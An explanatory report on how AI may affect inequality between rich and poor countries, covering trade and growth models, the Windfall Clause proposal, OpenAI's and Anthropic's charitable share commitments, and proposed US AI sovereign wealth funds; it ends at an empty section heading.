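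In the World Bank's baseline scenario, the share of people who use AI rises more than tenfold in low- and middle-income countries by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries still grows from 24 to 46 percentage points. Part of the increase comes from the assumption that use will eventually reach 95 percent in high-income countries and only 75 percent elsewhere. If AI spreads as mobile phones did, the gap could start to close much sooner.

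Slow adoption also affects what a country can sell. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of AI through international trade and concludes that countries need strong adoption at home to stay competitive in the industries that use AI most. Some developing countries also earn income by making parts of the equipment for AI. Low- and middle-income countries account for about a third of exports of AI-related goods, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Few low-income countries share in this trade.

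### Does catch-up growth end when machines replace labour?

So far AI has mostly helped people work faster. If it eventually does all the work, poor countries could lose their main way of getting richer. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, catch-up growth has become stronger since the late 1980s, and since 2000 poor countries have on average been closing the income gap with rich ones.

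Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse these gains. They expect the new technologies to reduce the need for the labour and natural resources that many developing countries sell, and to let a few winners take most of the market. Within one country, a government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Technological Advancement but Only for a Privileged Few*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, explains that this doesn't work when a whole country loses through trade, because the winners live under a different government.

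In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider the extreme case in which machines can run without workers. Poor countries can grow quickly today, they explain, because they have many workers and little equipment, so an imported machine makes those workers much more productive. Once machines don't need workers, having many people no longer makes a country a better place to put a machine. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

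A common approximation for today's economies is that output per person is proportional to the cube root of capital per person. A country with an eighth of a richer country's capital per person then has half its income per person, and an extra machine adds four times as much output there as in the richer country. If both countries save the same share of their income, the poorer one grows faster and catches up. If machines instead did everything and output were proportional to capital, the poorer country would have an eighth of the richer one's income, and an extra machine would add the same output in both. With equal saving rates, they would grow equally fast and the gap would never close.

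A country's gains from AI would depend mainly on who owns the capital. Robot factories could be built almost anywhere, but their profits would go to their owners. A country full of foreign-owned data centres would receive little beyond rent, taxes and payment for electricity.

Trammell and Patel think countries with valuable natural resources are only a small exception. Only about 5 percent of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa. They also think the gap could grow, because rich investors tend to save more and earn higher returns.

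All this depends on capital becoming a true substitute for labour, which it has not been so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that American capital and labour are complements, meaning that more machines make workers more valuable. If even a few important jobs still needed people, wages for those jobs could become very high, and poor countries would have plenty of workers to offer. Trammell and Patel do not say when full automation will come.

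Poor countries could still get richer if the proportional gap between them and rich countries stayed fixed. If output doubled everywhere, a person on $2,000 a year would have $4,000. A poor country could also close the gap by saving a larger share of its income than rich countries do, although people who can barely feed themselves can't save much. People who own nothing wouldn't benefit from proportional growth, so Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital.

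### The case for converging wages

A 2026 analysis reaches a more hopeful result for wages using a different theory, the Heckscher–Ohlin model, in which countries export goods that make heavy use of what they have in abundance. For example, Bangladesh has many workers without much formal education and exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers and exports microchips.

In this model, trade makes wages equal across countries for the same kind of work. A T-shirt sells for the same price wherever it comes from, so factories in different countries can pay the same wage for the same sewing. Rich countries are richer only because more of their people have skills that earn a higher wage. The income gap therefore depends on the mix of workers in each country and the extra pay for skill.

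The analysis assumes that AI can do skilled work, such as writing reports, but not physical work, such as sewing. As AI takes over more skilled work, the pay for that work falls. Unskilled workers become relatively scarce, so their pay rises. Rich countries have more skilled workers, so average wages in rich and poor countries move closer together.

In an invented world of 100 people, 20 live in the North and 80 in the South. Three quarters of Northerners are skilled, but only a quarter of Southerners are. AI lowers the skilled wage from $40,000 to $20,000 and raises the unskilled wage from $10,000 to $15,000. It also earns its owners $1 million a year, 80 percent of which goes to owners in the North.

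| Average per person | North | South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | $32,500 | $17,500 | 1.9 |
| Wages with AI | $18,750 | $16,250 | 1.2 |
| Income from owning AI | $40,000 | $2,500 | 16 |
| Total income with AI | $58,750 | $18,750 | 3.1 |

Wages converge, but total incomes diverge because the North owns most of the AI. The South ends up slightly better off than before but much further behind the North. In this example, the South would have to own 53 percent of the AI to keep the income ratio at 1.9. With the analysis's own numbers, it would need about two thirds, and it currently owns only a low single-digit share. The required share is high because most people live in the South, and each of them needs a share of the income.

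### Which assumptions matter most

The three theories disagree mainly because they describe different kinds of AI and different markets.

| | Imported AI | Heckscher–Ohlin | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI replaces | Mostly unskilled work in one sector | Skilled work everywhere | All work |
| Where goods are sold | At home | Worldwide | Not important |
| Who receives AI's income | A foreign monopolist | Owners, mostly in rich countries | Owners of any capital |
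| Result for poor countries | Possible loss compared with having no AI | Wages catch up, incomes don't | Catch-up stops |

AI's effect on wages depends on the kind of work it replaces. Today's models are better at office work than at physical work, and the World Bank finds that automation threatens more jobs in rich countries. Both fit the Heckscher–Ohlin assumption. But AI might help skilled workers instead of replacing them. Their pay would then rise, and rich countries, which have more of them, would pull further ahead. The usage data don't show which is happening, because an hour saved may mean that a professional gets more done or that an employer needs fewer professionals.

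Trade matters because workers can benefit from higher world demand only if they produce something the world buys, as garment workers in Bangladesh do. Many people in the poorest countries are street traders or farmers who grow food for their families, and they mostly can't benefit this way. The same work also pays very different wages in different countries, and skills explain only about half of the income gap between countries. The other half comes from things like poor roads and badly run firms, and it would remain even if the extra pay for skill disappeared.

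How much of AI's income is rent depends on competition. If many suppliers sell equally good AI, most of the benefit goes to users. The loss in the imported-AI model then disappears, as does much of the divergence in the Heckscher–Ohlin analysis. But competition would not restore catch-up growth under full automation. Ordinary profits on robots and data centres would still go to their owners, and people without capital would have no wages to spend on the cheap goods.

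Wages in rich and poor countries could therefore converge for a time and then become less important. If AI takes over office work years before robots can sew, build and harvest, workers in poor countries may see their relative pay rise. That would be the best time for those countries to save and buy shares in the machines, because their workers' labour would be worth little once robots could do those jobs too.

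## Can an AI company bind itself to share a windfall?

Poor countries own few shares in AI companies and have little money to buy more, but the companies could promise part of their future profits to the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched such a promise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI company would pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling (he suggested a trillion dollars a year) and share any profit above that among all of humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a proposal for a binding commitment, and a longer version appeared in 2020.

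### What the company would promise

The Windfall Clause is a commitment by an AI company to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, made before any company has a serious prospect of earning them. O'Keefe and his co-authors define "extremely large" profits as those no company could earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. They measure profits against gross world product, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger the clause. Their illustrative scale works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The dollar amounts here assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

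| Profit as a share of gross world product | Yearly profit | Share of this slice that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

A company that earned 2 percent of gross world product would make $2.4 trillion a year. It would owe

1% × $1,080bn + 20% × $1,200bn = $10.8bn + $240bn = $250.8bn

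That is slightly more than a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $31 each a year. Almost all of it is owed on the second half of the profit, since a company that earned exactly 1 percent of gross world product would owe only $10.8 billion.

The proposal does not name the recipients. Whoever distributes the money should spend it effectively, be accountable for their decisions, have public legitimacy and be acceptable to the signing companies. Possible uses include retraining and support for people who lose their jobs to automation. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the clause's ability to send money across borders one of its main advantages over most taxes, but their terms don't set a minimum share for other countries.

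### Why sign before there is a windfall?

A promise to give away money that will probably never arrive has a low expected cost. O'Keefe and his co-authors considered a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected gross world product to be $268 trillion. Under the scale above, the company would owe $488 billion a year, and they assumed it would owe this forever. They discounted these payments to the present, multiplied by the 1 percent chance, and got a cost of $649 million. This was about 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in cash in 2015.

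Their figure is somewhat low, because at the 10 percent discount rate they state, the cost is about $1 billion. But Gilead's donation was for a single year, while the $1 billion covers every payment the company would ever make. In return, the company would show its staff, customers and regulators that it meant what it said about benefiting humanity.

The promise becomes expensive once a windfall looks plausible. Suppose a company today sees a 20 percent chance of owing $250.8 billion a year, starting in about ten years. By the same method, signing would cost it about $190 billion. This cost may help explain why no leading developer has signed.

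### Does company law allow it?

Directors of American companies have to act in the company's best interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess how they do this, and judges have upheld gifts to charity on the theory that donations benefit the company. A donation of $250 billion a year would be harder to defend on that theory. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it.

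"The Windfall Clause" compares the clause with share options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. The comparison is imperfect, because Facebook got Zuckerberg's work in return, while a company that signs the clause gets only goodwill. Judging the clause by what was reasonable at signing also gives less protection to a company that waits until a windfall is likely.

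Some developers have more freedom. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law of England and Wales probably allows the clause too. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must do what they honestly think is most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders as a whole, and must consider the long term and the company's effect on the community. Because the test depends mainly on what directors believe, a board with a sincere business reason for signing would be hard to challenge.

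Two old cases suggest when a company may give money away. In *Evans v Brunner, Mond* (1921), the court let a chemical company give £100,000 to universities and scientific institutions because the company needed trained scientists. In *Hutton v West Cork Railway* (1883), the court stopped a company from making gifts to its officers while it was winding up, because it had no future business that the gifts could help.

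An English company would also have to make the promise enforceable. Contract law normally requires the other side to give something in return, but a company can avoid this by signing a deed, a formal document that is binding without it. Section 173 of the Act then allows later directors to honour the agreement even though it limits their choices. Shareholders could also change the directors' duty by writing the charitable purpose into the company's articles, though three quarters of the votes would normally be enough to remove it. No court in either country has ruled on a windfall clause.

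### Would sharing the prize make the race safer?

O'Keefe and his co-authors mainly wanted to spread wealth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) asks whether the clause could also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. The paper adds the clause to Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman's earlier model of an AI race.

In the model, several companies race to build AI that would change society permanently. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go if it ignored safety, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A company's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest company wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad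 it is for a company to see a rival win, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Suppose one of two companies leads by 0.3 in capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the follower and losing would be worth 0.4, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win, and winning would then be worth less than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader therefore settles on 0.6, which is its lead divided by enmity, and the probability of disaster is 40 percent.

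Now both companies promise to donate a fraction τ of the prize. They care somewhat about the good causes that would receive it. The donation enmity, d, is 0 if a company values the donation as much as its own profit and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

This is less than 1 whenever d is less than 1, so losing becomes less bad compared with winning, and the leader can act more safely. The next table continues the example with d at 0.2. The middle row uses the share that a company earning 2 percent of gross world product would donate under the illustrative scale.

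| Share of the prize donated | Probability of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10.45% | 66% | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The winner gains from donating half its prize because it no longer has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. In this example, donating about 45 percent would be enough to remove the danger. The illustrative scale calls for much smaller donations and makes little difference.

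Companies in the model join if they would be better off with everyone joining than with nobody joining. To prevent free riding, the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. Bova and colleagues found that signing becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With two companies that don't yet know who is ahead, enmity of 0.5, and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 23 percent. Both companies would then pledge the whole prize if d were at most about 0.42. With five companies, the risk rises to 45 percent and the limit on d to 0.67, so they would sign even if they liked the good causes less than a rival's victory.

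A company with a lead so large that it would be fully safe anyway has no selfish reason to sign. The results also depend on some generous assumptions. Every serious competitor, including those in other countries, has to sign and believe that the winner will pay. The model also assumes that extra safety always slows a company down and that disaster hurts all companies equally. It therefore supports a large, universal pledge more than the modest one O'Keefe and his co-authors used as an illustration.

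### How a company could avoid paying

The clause depends on reported profit, which a company can reduce. If a company that would have made $2.4 trillion spent half of it on research, it would report $1.2 trillion and owe $10.8 billion instead of $250.8 billion. Spending on data centres would only delay most of the payment, because accounts spread the cost over the life of the equipment, but a fast-growing company could keep delaying for years. The company with $2.4 trillion in profit could also split into twenty companies that earned $120 billion each and owed nothing.

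O'Keefe and colleagues accept that loopholes are a danger but think careful drafting can close some of them. A contract could define profit precisely and count all related companies together. Donating shares would deal with reinvestment better, since a company's shares become more valuable when it reinvests its profits well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside shares for public purposes.

The windfall may also never come, or may go to companies that have not signed. Payments start at a yearly profit of $120 billion, which is about equal to the combined annualized sales of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. Nvidia had already passed that threshold a year earlier, if its operating profit of $36 billion a quarter counts. If it had signed, it would have owed about $240 million a year.

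The clause is less needed if competition keeps profits low. A large profit divided among many companies is a harder case. Ten companies that each earned $120 billion would make $1.2 trillion together and donate nothing. The scale includes a 1 percent rate so that companies start paying before a true windfall, but this rate raises little money. A lower threshold would raise more but make companies less willing to sign.

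O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that it might be better overall for governments to tax the profits. But they argue that persuading one company is easier than persuading a political majority, an advantage the clause also has over the public funds that some developers have proposed. They also suggest that the clause could excuse a company from giving more once its taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit. A tax rise in the home country could then cut the money going abroad.

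Who controls the donations affects safety as well as fairness. Suppose managers choose the causes, and as a result the winner values its donations as much as its own profit, while the losers dislike those donations as much as they dislike the winner's profit. The winner's prize is then worth 1 and the loser's 1 − e, the same as without the clause, so the race is just as dangerous. It could be more dangerous if managers would rather run an enormous charity than make money for shareholders. Giving control to an independent body, such as the fund that the non-profit Windfall Trust is planning, would avoid this problem, but managers might be less willing to sign.

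Finally, the winner may want to renegotiate. In the two-company example, a leader that had pledged the whole prize would get 0.80. Once it knew how far ahead it was, it would prefer to cut the pledge to 45 percent and get 0.91. Bova and colleagues conclude that early promises are still credible, because even the full pledge is better for the leader than the 0.60 it would get with no clause. This explains why a company would keep its promise during the race. Once it had won safely, it would do best by keeping everything, but the model assumes that it pays anyway. They acknowledge that a winner might even become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

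### How OpenAI's cap disappeared

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019. It had begun as a non-profit but needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a profit-making arm with a cap on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, or at most $1 billion on a $10 million investment. OpenAI expected to give later investors a lower multiple. Anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit.

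OpenAI loosened the caps before anyone reached them. According to press reports, it agreed to raise them by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years. In May 2025 it announced it would replace the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a cap had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors also had leverage, since SoftBank could halve its planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The change took effect in October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and agreed not to oppose it.

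The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on the excess for about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. To see what it gave up, suppose the caps had totaled $1 trillion. This number is invented, and the table leaves out the right to extra shares.

| Total value that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Non-profit's part with caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
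|---|---|---|
| $500bn | Nothing | $130bn |
| $1.35tn | $350bn | $351bn |
| $5tn | $4tn | $1.3tn |

The exchange left the foundation better off if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company and much worse off if there was an enormous windfall, the case the cap was meant for. The foundation also received something it could use sooner, and it kept the power to appoint the company's board. Still, OpenAI made its promise when a windfall seemed remote, and the company's owners replaced it six years later, when a windfall began to look possible. People outside the company had no contract that let them insist on the original terms, so they depended on two state officials who supervise charities.

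At the end of 2025 the foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. The foundation is now the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million during the year, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it owned at year's end.

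US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, with $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion, but it is not a private foundation. It also can't easily sell most of its wealth before OpenAI goes public.

Nearly all the 2025 money went to Americans. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that 208 US non-profits shared $40.5 million, which they could spend as they liked. It also reports that in eight months of 2026 the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million. The article carries a notice that AI wrote it from public information, so the 2026 figures need better confirmation. If they are right, the foundation's giving is growing fast, though $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of what it owned at the start of the year.

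The OpenAI Foundation plans to commit an initial $25 billion, mainly to medical research and protection against AI's risks. New medicines could help people everywhere, but they would reach poor countries only if those countries could afford them. On its website, the foundation also describes work on voice-operated AI and forecasts for small farmers, without giving amounts.

### What Anthropic's owners have promised

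Anthropic never capped its investors' profits. Its promises consist mostly of shares and fall into three parts. The values here are based on November's offering price of $83 a share.

| | Size | Value at $83 a share | What could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | $70bn | The company owns the fund and has published no timetable |
| Staff donations and company match | Shares pledged by about half of staff | About $66bn | Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
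| Founders' pledge | 80% of seven founders' shares | $112bn | The founders can withdraw it |

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5 percent of the company's shares, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites a report that the baseline is the offering price of $83 a share, which would mean the board could first add shares at $124.50. At that price, an extra 2 percent would be worth about $42 billion.

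This is the closest thing to a Windfall Clause that a leading developer has adopted. Its share grows with the company's value, so reinvested profits count. Stockholders' approval also avoids much of the legal difficulty that O'Keefe and his co-authors tried to solve. But the additions are at the board's discretion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares stay under Anthropic's control until the fund gives something away. It may make large donations to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic's example is workers displaced by AI, but it doesn't say in which countries.

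The staff programme is further along. According to Canelakes, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and would receive about $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the match as a glimpse of the riches about to reach non-profits. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which the donor recommends grants. Donors can't take the money back, but no law sets a date by which it must reach a working charity.

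The founders' pledge is the largest and the weakest. Anthropic's prospectus calls it a voluntary and revocable expression of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. However, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that a founder can part with 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board. This makes a large donation easier for the founders, but it also means that the donation would not spread control of the company.

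In October, Anthropic said that about 20 percent of its shares would go to the public good, as ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports. The separate estimates add up to about 18 percent. The dollar amounts all change with the share price. At $110 a share, the price reached by 1 December, the fund, staff pledges and match would be worth about $180 billion, compared with $136 billion at the offering price.

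### How much has reached poorer countries?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a total for poorer countries, and the amounts that are public are small. Dastin reported for Reuters in May 2026 on two agreements with the Gates Foundation. In January, OpenAI and the foundation promised $50 million to support 1,000 African clinics and their communities with AI by 2028, or about $50,000 per clinic. In May, Anthropic and the foundation promised $200 million over four years for health, education and other public goods.

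Anthropic's half of the second agreement is staff time and credits for using Claude. Such help can be valuable, as the maths tutor in Ghana suggests, but recipients can't spend credits on a nurse or a power supply. A credit worth $100 at list price also costs the developer only the computing. Even if everything promised in both agreements went to poor countries, the total would be $250 million over several years, and at least $100 million of that is the Gates Foundation's money.

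Anthropic's other gifts have mostly stayed near home. It has pledged $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help poor and homeless people, and a firefighters' toy collection. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to fellowships that place early-career workers at non-profits. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to a savings programme for American children (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

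Some money connected with AI goes to the poorest people. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a non-profit. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, the funder they created, raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs most of its grants to health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving said it expected considerably more funding for such work in future, so the prospect of AI wealth is already affecting what donors spend. However, the couple's fortune came mainly from Facebook, so the whole $1 billion should not be counted as money from AI.

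Charities are preparing for more donations. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has arranged a larger supply of phones. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. About 6 percent of American donations normally go to international causes. At that share, $2.2 billion of the $37 billion would go abroad each year, slightly more than 1 percent of what rich governments spend on official aid.

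The share could be much higher, because many of Anthropic's early staff have ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to give where money does the most good and has long favoured global health. If half of the $37 billion went abroad, that would be $18.5 billion, or about a tenth of official aid. But these donors also support AI safety and animal welfare, and the pledges don't commit them to giving to poor countries.

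## Would national AI wealth funds pay anyone abroad?

Donors can choose which countries they help, whereas a government that owned part of the AI industry could give people a right to payments. In 2026, politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump took up this idea. But none of the American plans would pay people in other countries, except perhaps Americans living there, and the largest plan would take more than a trillion dollars from foreign shareholders. User countries would probably need their own funds to benefit in this way.

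### How Alaska and Norway do it

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its citizens. Legislators decide what money goes in, how much may come out each year and what it may pay for. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into its Permanent Fund, which buys shares, bonds and property. The fund has built up $91 billion since 1976, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

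Most Alaskans have received a yearly dividend since 1982. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. The amount depends on politics and investment returns, because the fund also helps pay for the state budget. Alaska takes out about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, or around $4 billion. Cheques of $1,200 for a little over 600,000 people use less than a fifth of that.

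Norway's fund, which dates from 1990, invests the country's petroleum revenue abroad. The government spends about 3 percent of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget, rather than sending people cheques. The British magazine Prospect values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. At 3 percent, annual spending from the fund is about $11,700 per citizen.

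Both governments already controlled the oil. They turned it into cash and bought a safer mix of assets. AI companies belong to other people, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The US government has no surplus to invest, so it would have to borrow to buy the shares, take them from their owners as a tax, or accept them as a gift.

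A fund that held only AI shares would also be much riskier than Norway's, which owns shares in thousands of companies in many industries. Oil brings in money as soon as it is sold, while fast-growing technology companies usually reinvest their profits and pay shareholders little or nothing.

### Four American plans

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on every company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each company would pay by issuing new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. It would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would halve.

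The bill would also require a company that later issued more shares to give the fund an equal number. If a company raised $100 from new investors, the fund's half would become $50 more valuable, and the existing private owners would lose that $50. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, which raised about $93.5 billion, they would lose about $47 billion. This rule would make it much more expensive for developers to raise money for data centres.

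OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from. Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman had earlier suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own half of each company after about 28 years. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

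Altman then discussed a more specific offer with the Trump administration, under which OpenAI would give the government 5 percent of its shares. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values that stake at about $42.6 billion, using OpenAI's March valuation. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November, it would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American if the government distributed it all at once.

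The fourth plan relies on voluntary gifts to Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. *Hoosier native Brad Gerstner is the architect of Trump Accounts* (Gerber, 2026) credits the accounts to Gerstner, a venture capitalist. He has predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within a year (Bennett, 2026, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*). That would be roughly $1,400 for each of the country's 72 million children.

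| | Where the shares come from | Size | Who controls them | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A one-time tax | 50% of large AI companies, about $7tn | Seven commissioners, with votes and board seats | "The American people" |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | "Every citizen" |
| Altman's offer | A gift from OpenAI, and from other developers if they agree | 5% of OpenAI, about $63bn | Undecided | American households |
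| Gifts to Trump Accounts | Companies and their founders | Over $100bn, if Gerstner is right | Families, but they can't sell donated shares for five years | American children |

### Where the plans stand

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. However, Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund.

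Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. Federal agencies have instead invested $27 billion in 30 deals, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Any income goes back to the government, and no rule directs it to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary favours putting AI shares into Trump Accounts.

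Altman's offer has not led to a deal. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary, and Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. In October, Trump told TIME that he "might" take a stake in AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) quotes that interview and cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that Altman had privately rejected the plan.

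The voluntary gifts have progressed furthest. In November, SpaceX (2026), which develops AI as well as rockets, promised one new share to every active Trump Account. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, will match this but cannot transfer his shares until June 2027. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, explains that SpaceX's other shareholders pay for the company's half because new shares dilute theirs. At October's price of about $148 a share, each child's two shares would be worth about $296.

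Taxpayers also pay for part of the founders' gifts, because donors can deduct the full market value of their shares and avoid capital gains tax on them (Brady, 2026, *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*). Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*, suspect that donors also want to improve the industry's image. They quote the US Treasury, which expects donors to hope that families who hold the shares for five years will feel they have a stake in the company.

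### What would $7 trillion pay?

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 343 million people = $1,020 each

This assumes that the whole payout is sent out as cheques. But Sanders also wants the fund to help pay for health care, education and housing, and would let Congress decide how to divide the money. If Congress followed Alaska's recent practice, each American would get a cheque for about $200.

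It is also unclear where the $350 billion in cash would come from. Under the bill, the fund could not be forced to sell shares to make payouts, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic's portion, based on its offering price, would be $75 billion, more than a year of sales at its third-quarter rate.

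Chipmakers could pay more. If Nvidia paid out its entire pre-tax operating profit at its late-2025 rate, the fund would receive $72 billion, or $210 per American, but Nvidia would have nothing left to invest. Cameron notes that technology shares typically pay dividends of about 0.5 percent, a tenth of the 5 percent rate. At 0.5 percent, the fund would collect $35 billion, or about $100 per person.

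Congress could amend the bill to let the fund sell shares. As Cameron objects, the government would then lose the votes that are supposed to give the public control, but it would lose them slowly. If the fund sold 4.5 percent of its shares each year to make up the difference, its stake in a typical company would fall from 50 percent to about 32 percent after ten years. The fund would probably still be the largest shareholder.

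The shares could also lose value, perhaps because of the bill itself, since Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose no money of its own. But a fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any fall in value, and a programme that relied on the fund's payout would need money from elsewhere.

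Even the full $350 billion is small compared with what workers could lose to AI. Prospect puts American wages at almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the payout would replace less than 3 percent of them. Supporters can reply that the fund would grow with the industry. If AI companies tripled in value, the same formula would give each American about $3,000. The payout would be largest when the owners of AI do best, which may also be when workers most need help. It would be much less useful if AI destroyed many jobs while competition kept the companies' profits low.

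### Would the government go easy on its own companies?

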